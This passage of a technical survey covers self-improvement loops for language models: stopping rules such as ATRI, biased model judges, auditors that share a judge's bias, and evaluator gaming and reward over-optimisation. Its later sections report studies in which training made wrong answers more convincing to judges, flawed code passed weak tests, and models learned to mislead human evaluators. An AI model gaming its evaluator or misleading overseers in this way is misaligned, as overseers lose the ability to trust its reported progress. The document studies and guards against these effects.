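The fall in entropy barely affected accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test, which went from 57.3% to 56.7%. It mainly made the model's confidence less reliable. Accuracy among the fifth of answers the model was most sure of dropped from 86.7% to 80.0%. Entropy loss alone therefore doesn't explain a 14-point decline like the one in the mathematics run. In that run, accuracy and the variety of solutions both fell after round 4. Entropy loss may have contributed to the drop in accuracy, but the two declines could also have had a common cause.

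Entropy was also a poor warning sign there. Wang and colleagues tracked the model's entropy, the variance of its rewards and two measures of how varied its text was. All four fluctuated over the 15 rounds without signalling the decline.

### Stopping by rounds or by score

Developers can stop a loop after a set number of rounds, when its score stops improving, or when its new data only repeat earlier data.

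| Rule | What it needs | Stops too early when | Stops too late when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of rounds | a budget | the model is still improving at the limit | the peak comes well before the limit |
| Patience: stop after k rounds without a new best score | a labelled held-out test and k extra rounds | a dip or a run of bad luck lasts k rounds | lucky scores keep setting new records |
| Plateau test: stop when a confidence interval rules out a worthwhile gain | a large held-out test and a definition of "worthwhile" | gains pause and would have resumed | the test is too small to rule anything out |
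| Threshold on new information | the data from consecutive rounds and a small extra model | the model is still learning from familiar data | the data keep changing without becoming more useful |

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds is the simplest rule and makes the cost predictable, but the best number varies even between methods applied to the same model and task. Across the six loops that Wang and colleagues followed, accuracy averaged 39.0% at round 15 and 47.2% at each loop's best round. Stopping at round 4 would have suited the plain loop but ended the other five three to five rounds before their peaks. A pilot run can suggest a better number if the later run uses a similar model, method and task.

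A patience rule adapts to the run, but test noise can trigger it. Suppose two successive models disagree on 10% of 500 test tasks. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a model that is truly one point better has roughly a one-in-four chance of scoring lower than its predecessor. The risk is greater if the predecessor's score is a record, because record scores are often partly luck.

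A real dip can have the same effect. When Zhong and colleagues used STaR to train models on MedQA, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 38.1% to 36.0% in the first round, recovered to 37.8% in the second and reached 38.5% in the third. A patience of one or two rounds would have ended the loop before the third. The loss would have been small here, because a gain of 0.4 points is well within the noise of a 1,273-question test, but the rule would also have missed a large late gain.

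A plateau test takes this noise into account. The developer first chooses the smallest gain that would justify another round, say one point, then estimates the latest gain with a confidence interval. The loop stops when the whole interval lies below one point. In the example with 500 tasks, a 95% interval extends about 2.8 points either way, so a measured gain of zero would not be enough to stop the loop. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,800 tasks.

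Stopping as soon as the interval includes zero treats a lack of evidence as evidence of a plateau. If the measured gain is one point, the interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8, which includes both no gain and a large one. Smaller tests give wider intervals, so a loop with a small test would stop almost immediately under this version of the rule.

A plateau in one score can also hide a decline in another. In *From Memorization to Creativity*, Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026) ended a loop after 22 rounds because its scores had levelled off. In the loop, a language model wrote small image classifiers, a script trained each one briefly, and the language model then trained on the designs that were new and at least 40% accurate. The mean accuracy of designs that ran rose from 28.1% in round 1 to 51.0% in round 18 and was 49.5% in round 22.

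But the share of designs that ran at all fell from 59.1% to 41.8% between rounds 18 and 22. Multiplying this by the share of working designs that reached 40% accuracy gives the share of all attempts that succeeded, which fell from about 57% to 39%. The share of designs that ran also fell in the runs on two other image collections. Khalid and colleagues suggest that the model had become specialised in accurate designs at the expense of valid code. A plateau test on the share of all attempts that succeeded would have given a clearer reason to return to round 18.

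### ATRI and the threshold on new information

Wang and colleagues propose ATRI (Adaptive Training Regulation via Information-gain), a method that needs no labelled test. It measures whether a round's training data differ from the previous round's, on the reasoning that a model has little left to learn from data like those it has just trained on.

At the start of round t, ATRI takes a fresh copy of Pythia-160M, a very small language model, and trains it for one pass on the questions and answers from round t − 1. This proxy learns what the old data look like. ATRI then computes the proxy's average loss per token on the new data and on the old data. The loss is high for text that the proxy finds hard to predict. The "learnable information gain" is the difference:

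C_t = average loss on new data − average loss on old data.

The loop stops once C_t has been below a tenth of C_1 for two consecutive rounds. For example, if the first round's new data have a loss of 1.9 and the old data have a loss of 1.5, then C_1 is 0.4 and the threshold is 0.04. If C_2, C_3 and C_4 are 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, the loop stops after round 4.

ATRI also uses the proxy within each round to weight the training data. A question or answer gets more weight the further its loss exceeds the previous round's average, and none if its loss is below that average. This weighting is optional, because the stopping rule works without it on any loop that saves its data.

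The proxy has to be small and briefly trained, because a large or heavily trained one would also predict text well when it is somewhat unlike the old data, and so fail to detect new material. But a proxy that is too small gives a noisy baseline. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the proxy adds 2.2% to the compute of a round.

The measure has an exact interpretation in information theory. Let p_old and p_new be the distributions that produced the two sets of data, and q the distribution that the proxy has learned. The entropy H(p) is the average loss on data from p for a proxy that matches p perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the additional loss from using q instead:

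KL(p‖q) = average of log[p(x)/q(x)] over data x from p.

Since −log q(x) = −log p(x) + log[p(x)/q(x)], the average loss of q on data from p is H(p) + KL(p‖q). Applying this to both sets of data and subtracting gives

C = [H(p_new) + KL(p_new‖q)] − [H(p_old) + KL(p_old‖q)].

If the proxy fits the old data exactly, then q = p_old and the last term is zero, which leaves

C = KL(p_new‖p_old) + [H(p_new) − H(p_old)].

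All these quantities are averages per token. The measure, C, is therefore the shift between the two distributions plus the change in entropy. No real proxy fits exactly, but if the two distributions are the same, the losses cancel and C is zero whatever the proxy has learned. This is why a small proxy can detect when the data have stopped changing.

### How well the rule works

Wang and colleagues applied four rules to the six 15-round loops without changing how the loops trained. The table gives accuracy on MATH, with the selected round in brackets. "Patience" returns the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, once validation accuracy has failed to improve for two rounds. The last column picks the checkpoint with the best test score, which requires looking at the test. All the methods except STaR and the plain loop are forms of self-play, in which a model learns by competing with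 itself or solving problems it has written.

| Loop | Round 15 | Patience | ATRI's stopping rule | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 28.9% | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) | 43.0% (4) |
| STaR | 36.4% | 45.2% (8) | 44.9% (6) | 45.4% (9) |
| SPIN | 37.4% | 47.6% (7) | 46.6% (6) | 47.6% (7) |
| AZR | 41.6% | 48.1% (8) | 47.2% (7) | 48.3% (9) |
| R-Zero | 44.3% | 48.6% (10) | 47.9% (8) | 48.7% (9) |
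| R-Diverse | 45.5% | 49.6% (9) | 48.4% (7) | 49.9% (8) |
| Average | 39.01% | 47.01% | 46.32% | 47.15% |

ATRI's rule recovered most of what the loops would have lost by running for 15 rounds, but patience did better in five of the six loops and equally well in the other. In those five, ATRI stopped one to three rounds before the best checkpoint and lost up to 1.6 points. The reasons to use ATRI are therefore that it runs fewer rounds and can be used on tasks without labelled test data. Patience has to run two rounds past the checkpoint it returns, so it needed 9.7 rounds on average, while ATRI needed 6.3.

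The rule is not very sensitive to the threshold. The full method averaged 53.55% over seven mathematics benchmarks. Halving the threshold lowered that average by 0.37 points, and doubling it lowered the average by 0.34. Both changes are within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 points. Tripling the threshold, which makes the loop stop sooner, lowered the average by 1.09 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that stopping slightly late does less harm than stopping too early, but halving and doubling the threshold lowered the average by nearly the same amount, which doesn't support a general difference.

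The decision was also fairly stable when each round's data was resampled. With samples of the original size, 94% of trials stopped in the same round, and with samples a quarter of that size, 78% did. Standardising the length and format of the text did not change the usual stopping round either, so longer answers or different formatting alone do not explain the measure's results.

If the task changes, the alarm can come too late. In one run, the loop switched from mathematics to short Python programs. With the proxy still fitted to the last round of mathematics, the measure first fell below the threshold in round 8, two rounds after performance peaked. Because the rule requires two low values, the loop could not have stopped before round 9. Training the proxy on the first round of programs moved the alarm to round 5, one round before the peak. ATRI normally retrains its proxy every round,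 so this problem affects loops that keep an old proxy to save effort. The threshold may also need resetting, since it is a tenth of the first value in mathematics, which has no obvious meaning for programs.

### Familiar answers and random noise

The formula for C contains no term for correctness. A model might give four different answers to a question with equal probability, exactly one of them correct, and then give only one of the four in the next round. A proxy that fits the old data assigns each answer a probability of 1/4, so its loss is log 4 on every old answer and on the new one. The difference is zero whether or not the new answer is correct. In the identity, the KL divergence of log 4 cancels the fall in entropy from log 4 to 0.

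Accuracy on the question rises from 25% to 100% if the surviving answer is correct and falls to zero if it is wrong, but the measure is zero in both cases. If the four answers shrank to two and then to one, the measure would be zero at each step, producing the two low values required for ATRI to stop. Yet a self-training loop can gain much of its accuracy by narrowing its answers in this way, as Gemma did on the logic puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*.

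This may partly explain why ATRI stops early. In all six loops, accuracy kept rising for one to four rounds after the measure first fell below the threshold, which is consistent with the models still becoming more reliable on familiar problems. In real loops, the questions also change from round to round, so the measure does not depend only on this narrowing of answers.

Random noise produces the opposite error. Suppose a fault fills a round's data with tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. No model can predict such tokens with an average loss below log 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. If the old data had a loss of 1 nat, C would be at least 9.8, and the loop would treat the noise as a very informative round. C would drop to zero if the next round contained the same kind of noise, because the two rounds would have the same distribution. The stopping rule would therefore end the loop,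 but only after several rounds of training on useless data. A fault that kept changing could prevent the loop from stopping at all.

A verifier can remove most of this noise before training, and a small labelled test can show whether a narrowing of answers is helping. A developer with such a test could treat a low C as a reason to check accuracy rather than to stop. This would keep much of the saving, because the loop could skip the test in the early rounds, when the data are still changing quickly.

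### Stopping as a cost decision

Even a reliable forecast of the next gain does not settle whether to stop, because the gain has to be worth its cost. Let G be the change in the true score from one more round, v the value of a point and c the cost of the round. If the new model always replaces the old one, the round is worth running when

v × E[G] > c,

where E is the expected value. If the loop can return to the old model whenever the new one is worse, a decline costs only the wasted round, and the condition becomes

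v × E[max(G, 0)] > c.

Suppose the next round has a 30% chance of adding two points and a 70% chance of losing one. The expected change is −0.1 points, so a loop that can't return to the earlier model should stop. If the loop can roll back whenever the new model is worse, the expected gain is 0.6 points, and the round may be worth running. Rollback therefore justifies running longer. This calculation looks only one round ahead, so it can still undervalue a loop whose score dips before it rises.

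In the six loops, patience gained 0.69 points over ATRI's rule by running 3.3 more rounds, or about 0.2 points per round. Running all 15 rounds and then returning to the best checkpoint would have added at most another 0.14 points for 5.3 more rounds. For most purposes, the last five rounds would not have been worth running. Gains can also shrink quickly within one loop, as in *ECG-RSI*, where the external gain had almost disappeared by the third round.

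Saving every version of a 4-billion-parameter model for rollback takes about 8 gigabytes per round at two bytes per parameter, and this storage costs little compared with training. Restarting from a saved version also requires its training data and settings. If the loop restarts with nothing changed, the model's performance will probably decline again.

Rollback offers less protection when the test is noisy. In the example with 500 tasks, a model that has lost one point has about a one-in-four chance of outscoring the better one and replacing it. The highest of many checkpoint scores is also likely to be inflated by luck, so it needs a separate audit.

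A loop that has run out of its own data can be worth continuing if it is given new data. After ATRI stops the loop, an optional second phase separates the last round's answers into correct and incorrect ones and trains a proxy on each group. It then searches outside collections for problems that differ from the last round's data and resemble the incorrect group more than the correct one. Training on these problems raised the average score on the seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.55% to 55.67%. Some of the gain may come from having more data, although the selection rule did better than choosing the same number of problems at random. The phase also needs a suitable collection of outside problems.

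Neither formula includes damage that nobody measures. If the developer of the IRPO loop had used only GSM8K to decide when to stop and which version to keep, they would have chosen the model from the second round, which scored 92.0%. That model had already lost more than four points on the medical questions. A second test on unrelated tasks, with a limit on how far its score may fall, would have revealed this loss after one additional round. People may also halt a loop because they consider the system dangerous, whatever its scores and costs.

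## When the evaluator is systematically wrong

Promotion and stopping rules can allow for luck in a score, but they can't correct an evaluator that keeps erring in the same direction. Such an evaluator is miscalibrated, meaning that there is a systematic gap between the score it reports and the true score. Chen and colleagues split the error in a candidate's score into two parts,

e(c) = b(c) + ε(c),

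where b is the bias and ε is random noise.

Adding test items reduces random error but doesn't correct the evaluator's bias. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a model judge accepts every correct answer and 30% of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy then averages 72%. Increasing the test from 500 questions to 50,000 cuts the standard error from about 2 points to 0.2, but the average is still 12 points too high.

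If the bias is the same for every version of a system, it cancels out when the loop compares two versions. A judge that adds 12 points to every score leaves both the ranking and the gains intact. Constant error rates have a slightly different effect. If a judge accepts a share a of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy u gets an average score of

r = u × a + (1 − u) × f = f + (a − f) × u.

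Suppose a judge marks a fraction a of correct answers and a fraction f of incorrect answers as correct. As long as a is larger than f, a better model gets a higher score, but the measured gain is only the true gain multiplied by a − f. With a = 90% and f = 30%, a true gain of 5 points appears as 3. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that this judge overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates it for models above 75%.

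A judge that gets the average score right for one version of a model may still be unable to measure progress. For example, a judge that accepts 60% of answers at random gives the right score to a model with 60% accuracy, but would still report 60% if the model improved to 80%. Partly for this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which examines recalibrated judges, relies mainly on measures that score each judgment separately.

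A bias that grows from round to round is more dangerous, because it looks like progress. It can grow even if the evaluator never changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the evaluator's criteria from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator causes. For example, if a fixed evaluator tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident, a loop that keeps the highest scorers will favour versions that give more such answers. The evaluator then accepts a larger share of the wrong answers.

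### Correcting a score with labelled answers

Suppose a model's true accuracy stays at 60% for a whole run, and the judge accepts every correct answer. In the first round it also accepts 10% of the wrong answers, so the score is 64%. By the last round it accepts 30% of them, so the score has risen eight points to 72% even though the model has not improved.

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can remove the bias by solving the equation above for u:

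u = (r − f) / (a − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from epidemiology for correcting estimates of how common a disease is. Lee and colleagues apply it to model judges. People label a sample of answers as right or wrong, the judge grades the same answers, and the comparison gives a and f.

| | First round | Last round | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% | 0 |
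| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 10% | 30% | |
| Judge's score | 64% | 72% | 8 |
| Score corrected with the current error rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Score corrected with the first round's error rate | 60% | 69% | 9 |

Correcting with the old error rate gives (0.72 − 0.10) / 0.90, or about 69%. The correction even makes the false gain slightly larger, because dividing by a − f magnifies any remaining error.

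Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. A self-improvement loop can change both. It is also easy to assume that error rates are constant without checking. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's error rates from 164 labelled pairs and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. The full set included pairs from two human reviewers, but the labelled sample did not. The paper calls its assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

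*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's scores with borrowed error rates can make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark. On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened those gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma, where a − f was 0.09 and 0.18, than for Qwen, where it was 0.38 and 0.53.

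These two models are unrelated, and successive versions of one model may be more alike. But similar error rates do not make a shared correction reliable when the true difference is small. On mathematics, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the judges' reliability did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 and 5.7 points behind.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, uses labelled answers from the model under test. In its basic form, it subtracts the judge's average overstatement on those answers from the judge's overall score. In the last round of the example, the judge would overstate the score on the labelled answers by about 12 points, so the method would correct 72% to 60%. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that a refined version, PPI++, makes better use of the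 labels than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Labelling is most of the work in either method. In the example's last round, 100 labelled wrong answers give the corrected accuracy a margin of error of about 5 points either way, however many unlabelled answers the judge grades. A one-point margin would take about 2,600 labelled wrong answers. Only 40% of the model's answers are wrong, so people would have to label about 6,600 to find that many. Without the judge, the same margin would take about 9,200 labels, so the judge saves less than a third of the labelling.

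Correcting an automated judge's estimates with human labels often doesn't reduce the number of labels needed. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimates to beat direct human evaluation with the same number of labels, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The corrected Chatbot Arena estimates had confidence intervals 18 to 27 points wide on average, far too wide to detect a typical gain between rounds.

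### Known biases of model judges

Position bias affects judges that compare two answers. If a judge favours whichever answer comes first and the loop always puts the new version first, the new version benefits every time. Asking again with the answers swapped reduces this effect but doubles the number of judge calls. Length bias may lead a loop to select versions that simply write more. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that self-preference, a judge's bias towards its own text, persists even when the judge grades against an objective rubric.

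Recent measurements show that a judge's error also depends heavily on its instructions and on whose answers it grades. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Llama-3.1-8B judge 16 programs for each of 120 problems and select one per problem. Under strict instructions, the judge accepted 10.6 percentage points fewer of the selected programs than passed unit tests, but under more lenient instructions it accepted 72.2 points more. If developers rewrote a judge's instructions between rounds, the new wording could shift scores by more than any plausible improvement in the model.

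Self-preference does not always outweigh a judge's other biases. One of Fiedler's two judges, Gemma 4 31B, underrated the older Gemma model relative to Qwen. Fiedler also cites JudgeBench, a 2025 benchmark on which judges' accuracy ranged from near chance to around 80%. A developer therefore has to measure a judge's error rates on the system being evaluated, rather than apply a standard correction for each known bias.

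### A judge that accepts more while accuracy stays flat

Zhou's main experiment, the self-judging case that Chen and colleagues cite, measured a bias that grew during self-improvement. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems from GSM8K and graded its own answers without seeing the correct ones. In each of two rounds, it gave four answers to each of 128 training questions. The training procedure, direct preference optimization, paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and made the accepted one more likely.

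The audit used GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, which were not part of training. A script compared the model's final answers with the correct ones, and neither the judge nor the training procedure had access to the results. Over three runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

The judge was the same model that was being trained, so it might have become more lenient. To test this, Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge. On a subset of 128 test questions, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The answers themselves had therefore become more convincing. Length bias doesn't explain this, because the wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average than those accepted before. The later ones were neatly structured but contained arithmetic errors.

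A control experiment used the same training procedure but rewarded answers that matched the correct ones. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy barely changed. This indicates that the judge's rewards, not the training procedure, caused the growing gap.

The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, because a judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong ones. It could reach 80 points for a model with 20% accuracy, but only 10 for a model with 90%. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When the model could reason, it started at about 84% accuracy, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The headline result is therefore an extreme case, although large gaps also occur without suppressed reasoning. A smaller Qwen model solved about 30% of programming problems and, when judging its own answers,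 overstated that share by 27.5 points before any training. The risk is greatest on tasks that a model mostly fails, which are also where a loop has the most room to improve it.

The bias grows in only some runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy. The rate did not rise in the other two, so a developer who had done only one of those runs would have missed the problem.

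### When the auditor shares the bias

An audit by a different judge may seem to solve this problem, but the second judge can make some of the same mistakes. Chen and colleagues write the audit's error as λ × b(c) plus a remainder, where λ is the share of the development judge's bias that the auditor has in common. If the remainder averages zero for every system the loop can select, then

expected audited gain − expected true gain = λ × E[b(final system) − b(initial system)].

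In the earlier example, the judge's bias grew from 4 points to 12 with no real improvement. An auditor with λ = 0 would correctly report no gain, one with λ = 0.5 would report a gain of 4 points, and one with λ = 1 would report a gain of 8. A constant bias doesn't affect the reported gain, even if the auditor shares all of it, because only growth in the bias enters the formula.

Small increases in bias can add up over a long run. If λ is 0.5 and each of 20 accepted changes adds half a point of bias, the audit overstates the total gain by 5 points. If later changes reduce the bias instead, the audit understates the gain.

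Zhou had other models grade the answers from before and after training, which makes it possible to estimate λ. The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates in one run and the average accuracy over three runs, assuming that the remainder did not change on average.

| Auditor | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Gain it would report (points) | Approximate λ |
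|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the development judge | 65.1% | 90.6% | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 15 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 12 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 7 | 0.4 |

True accuracy fell by 0.7 points, yet every auditor would have shown a gain. All the questions were new to the model, and two of the auditors came from other model families, so neither new questions nor an auditor from another family is enough by itself. Llama shared the least bias, but the five-point gain it would have shown might be the most misleading result in the table, because a developer would easily believe it.

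Requiring all three judges to agree lowered the score but would still have shown a larger false gain than Llama alone. The judges tended to accept the same errors. After training, all three accepted 581 of the wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their mistakes had been independent. Changing the voting rule can't fully solve this, because a wrong answer that convinces every judge passes both a majority vote and a unanimous one.

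Changing the judge's procedure helped far more than changing its model family. Zhou had Qwen3-4B solve each problem without seeing the candidate's answer, then accept that answer only if it matched its own. With this procedure, the judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers before training and 1.0% after, so its λ was close to zero even though it was the same model as the development judge. Letting the judge see the candidate's answer also worked if it had to write down its own answer first, which reduced its acceptance of wrong answers to 1.2% on the 128-question subset. Only telling it to recompute the answer left the rate at 71.9%.

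This method requires that the judge can solve the problems and that a program can compare the answers. As a judge, Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, far more than it solved when answering with its reasoning suppressed. A loop would not have this advantage on problems that are hard for the model even when it reasons. On the programming problems, committing to a solution first increased the smallest judge's overstatement from 58.8 to 63.7 points, because most of its solutions were wrong.

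Shared bias is mainly a concern for tasks without tests or reference answers. Of the 90 studies in Chen and colleagues' census, 65 worked in domains where a program can check the results, and 57 of those used only execution or reference labels for the audit. Of the other 25, one used only human raters for the audit, four used only model judges, 15 combined different graders, and five reported no audit beyond the development tasks.

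### What the remedies cost

Measuring λ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. Chen and colleagues suggest a fixed labelled set, an executable check or an expert panel.

A fixed labelled set can contain either questions with correct answers or old model answers that people have marked right or wrong. Questions with correct answers need no more labelling after the first round, but they work only for short answers and become less useful as the loop reuses them. Marked answers can cover open-ended tasks, but they measure only how the judge handles old answers. In the worked example, a fixed judge would still accept 10% of the old wrong answers in the last round, so testing it on them would not detect that it now accepts 30% of the new wrong answers. The medical system MedRSI validates its judge once and then freezes it. This keeps the judge from changing, but its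 error rates can still change on new answers for the same reason.

Executable checks take few resources to run, though someone has to write them, and a judge's preference for plausible text doesn't affect their results. They can serve as a spot check even when a judge grades most of the work. Chen and colleagues describe MASS, a loop in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Its scores from model judges rose, but its results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. This is a reason to distrust the judged gains, but it doesn't disprove them, because the tests may measure different abilities.

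Expert panels can assess work that no program can check, such as a medical explanation or a research plan. If three experts each spend five minutes on 500 answers, the panel needs 125 hours. For a model with 60% accuracy, the estimate still has a margin of error of about 4 points. Having several experts assess each answer also lets a developer measure how often they disagree. But experts can share the judge's bias. Zhou cites a 2025 study in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead human evaluators, so a panel should check answers against evidence, not just rate how convincing they are.

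Periodic recalibration means labelling new answers from the current version and estimating the judge's error rates again. Similarly, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) applies a calibrated score to a new system only if a test indicates that the old calibration still holds. Fiedler recommends estimating a − f for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a strong warning against using the same error rates across models, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that doing so is safe.

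Detecting a large change in the judge's error rate takes far fewer labels than measuring a small gain in accuracy. In the worked example, labeling about 125 answers from the last round would yield about 50 wrong ones. Those would give an estimate of about 30% for the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, plus or minus 13 points, which clearly excludes the original 10%. But if that share had risen only to 15%, a developer would need about 500 labels for just a 50% chance of noticing. The smaller rise would still add two points to the score, more than many loops gain in their later rounds.

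## When the system exploits the evaluator

In Zhou's self-judging experiment, training kept rewarding wrong answers that the judge accepted, so such answers became more common. This is gaming, which means raising an evaluator's score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task better. Gaming doesn't require the model to intend to deceive its judge, because a loop that selects for a high score also selects for any behavior that exploits flaws to raise it.

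Suppose a coding model writes 1,000 programs. Of these, 100 are correct, and another 20 fail on empty inputs but pass the tests, which include no empty inputs. The loop keeps all 120. Those 20 flawed programs make up 2% of what the model wrote but 17% of what the loop kept.

### Selection, training and reasoning about the grader

The example so far involves only selection among candidates. The improver doesn't need to have any information about the tests, and the model has not changed. The risk grows with the number of candidates, because a larger search is more likely to find one that exploits a rare flaw in the tests.

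Training on the 120 accepted programs teaches the model to repeat the flaw. If it learns to reproduce them in exact proportion, 83% of its next programs will be correct, 17% will fail on empty inputs, and all of them will pass the tests. The measured score will have risen from 12% to 100% and the true score from 10% to 83%, so most of the gain is real. But further rounds with the same tests won't remove the flaw, because flawed and correct programs score the same.

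An agent that reasons about its grader can look for a flaw directly, so it may need only one attempt and no further training. For example, it may infer from its instructions or an error message what the grader checks, and do only that. A loop can combine all of these if an agent discovers a flaw, the promotion rule keeps the version that exploits it, and training on that version's work makes the exploit more common.

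### Why the true score rises and then falls

Exploitation of learned rewards is the best-studied case. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies, 34 of which used a model judge or the system's own judgment as part of the development signal.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a model optimises such a reward too far. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the true score, because human ratings would have cost too much. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to predict its labels. A language model then optimised the proxy's score in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.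 With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

The amount of optimisation is measurable as the KL divergence between the optimised model's answers and the initial model's. With d as its square root, the gold score follows

R(d) = d × (α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d × (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own α and β. For best-of-n sampling, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table below shows the shape of the curve using invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

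| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these constants, a developer who sampled 60,000 answers per question would get a worse result than one who sampled 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold score well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

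Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If true quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, the true score rises by an average of half a point for each extra point of proxy score. For the true score to fall, the proxy must have a flaw that matters more as answers become more extreme. For example, a reward model may learn to prefer length because longer answers are better throughout its training data, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind cause most of the decline.

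Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Increasing the optimised model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters did not make the decline start noticeably earlier. A penalty on KL divergence, a common safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though this may depend on the training settings.

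Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without an explicit reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the true score. Correcting the training objective for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so fixing one known flaw may not be enough.

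*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examined how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Performance was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, only more comparisons help, and they help slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which would raise the best performance by about 12%. This formula levels off where the earlier curve falls, but both imply that a fixed reward model supports only a limited amount of optimisation.

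### From one round to many

A loop can postpone the decline by training a new reward model on fresh human comparisons in each round. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and both constants stay the same, adding up the gains from the reinforcement-learning formula gives

R = d × (α − β log d + β log k).

The additional gain over a single round is βd log k. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it, and it can't hold for arbitrarily large k, because the predicted gain would grow without limit. The gain also depends on new comparisons of the current model's answers. A loop that keeps the same judge for ten rounds doesn't get this gain, because it continues along the same curve.

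Loops from 2026, including Zhou's, are consistent with this pattern, although they are too short to show the full curve. *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes language-model agents that run experiments on how to train simulated robots. In a plug-insertion task, adding a phase that pushes the plug further in raised the peak rate of strict success from 0.78% to 1.17% and the rate of near-success late in training from 7.4% to 14.1%. An even deeper push raised the reward but lowered both success measures.

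In the same project, the success rate on a nut-picking task reached high peaks during training, but these did not last through later training or reappear in a separate evaluation. Fixing a reward that levelled off too early produced the best policy for opening a drawer. These robot results are preliminary, and the success rates for plug insertion are so low that a few lucky attempts could noticeably change them.

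### A robot that parked on the boundary

A much longer run shows how an agent can exploit a simple geometric rule. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) had coding agents improve the software of a simulated household robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The target task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which takes about 15 steps. The agents could rewrite the robot's skills and install new perception models. Only people could change the harness (the evaluators, tests and memory around the agents).

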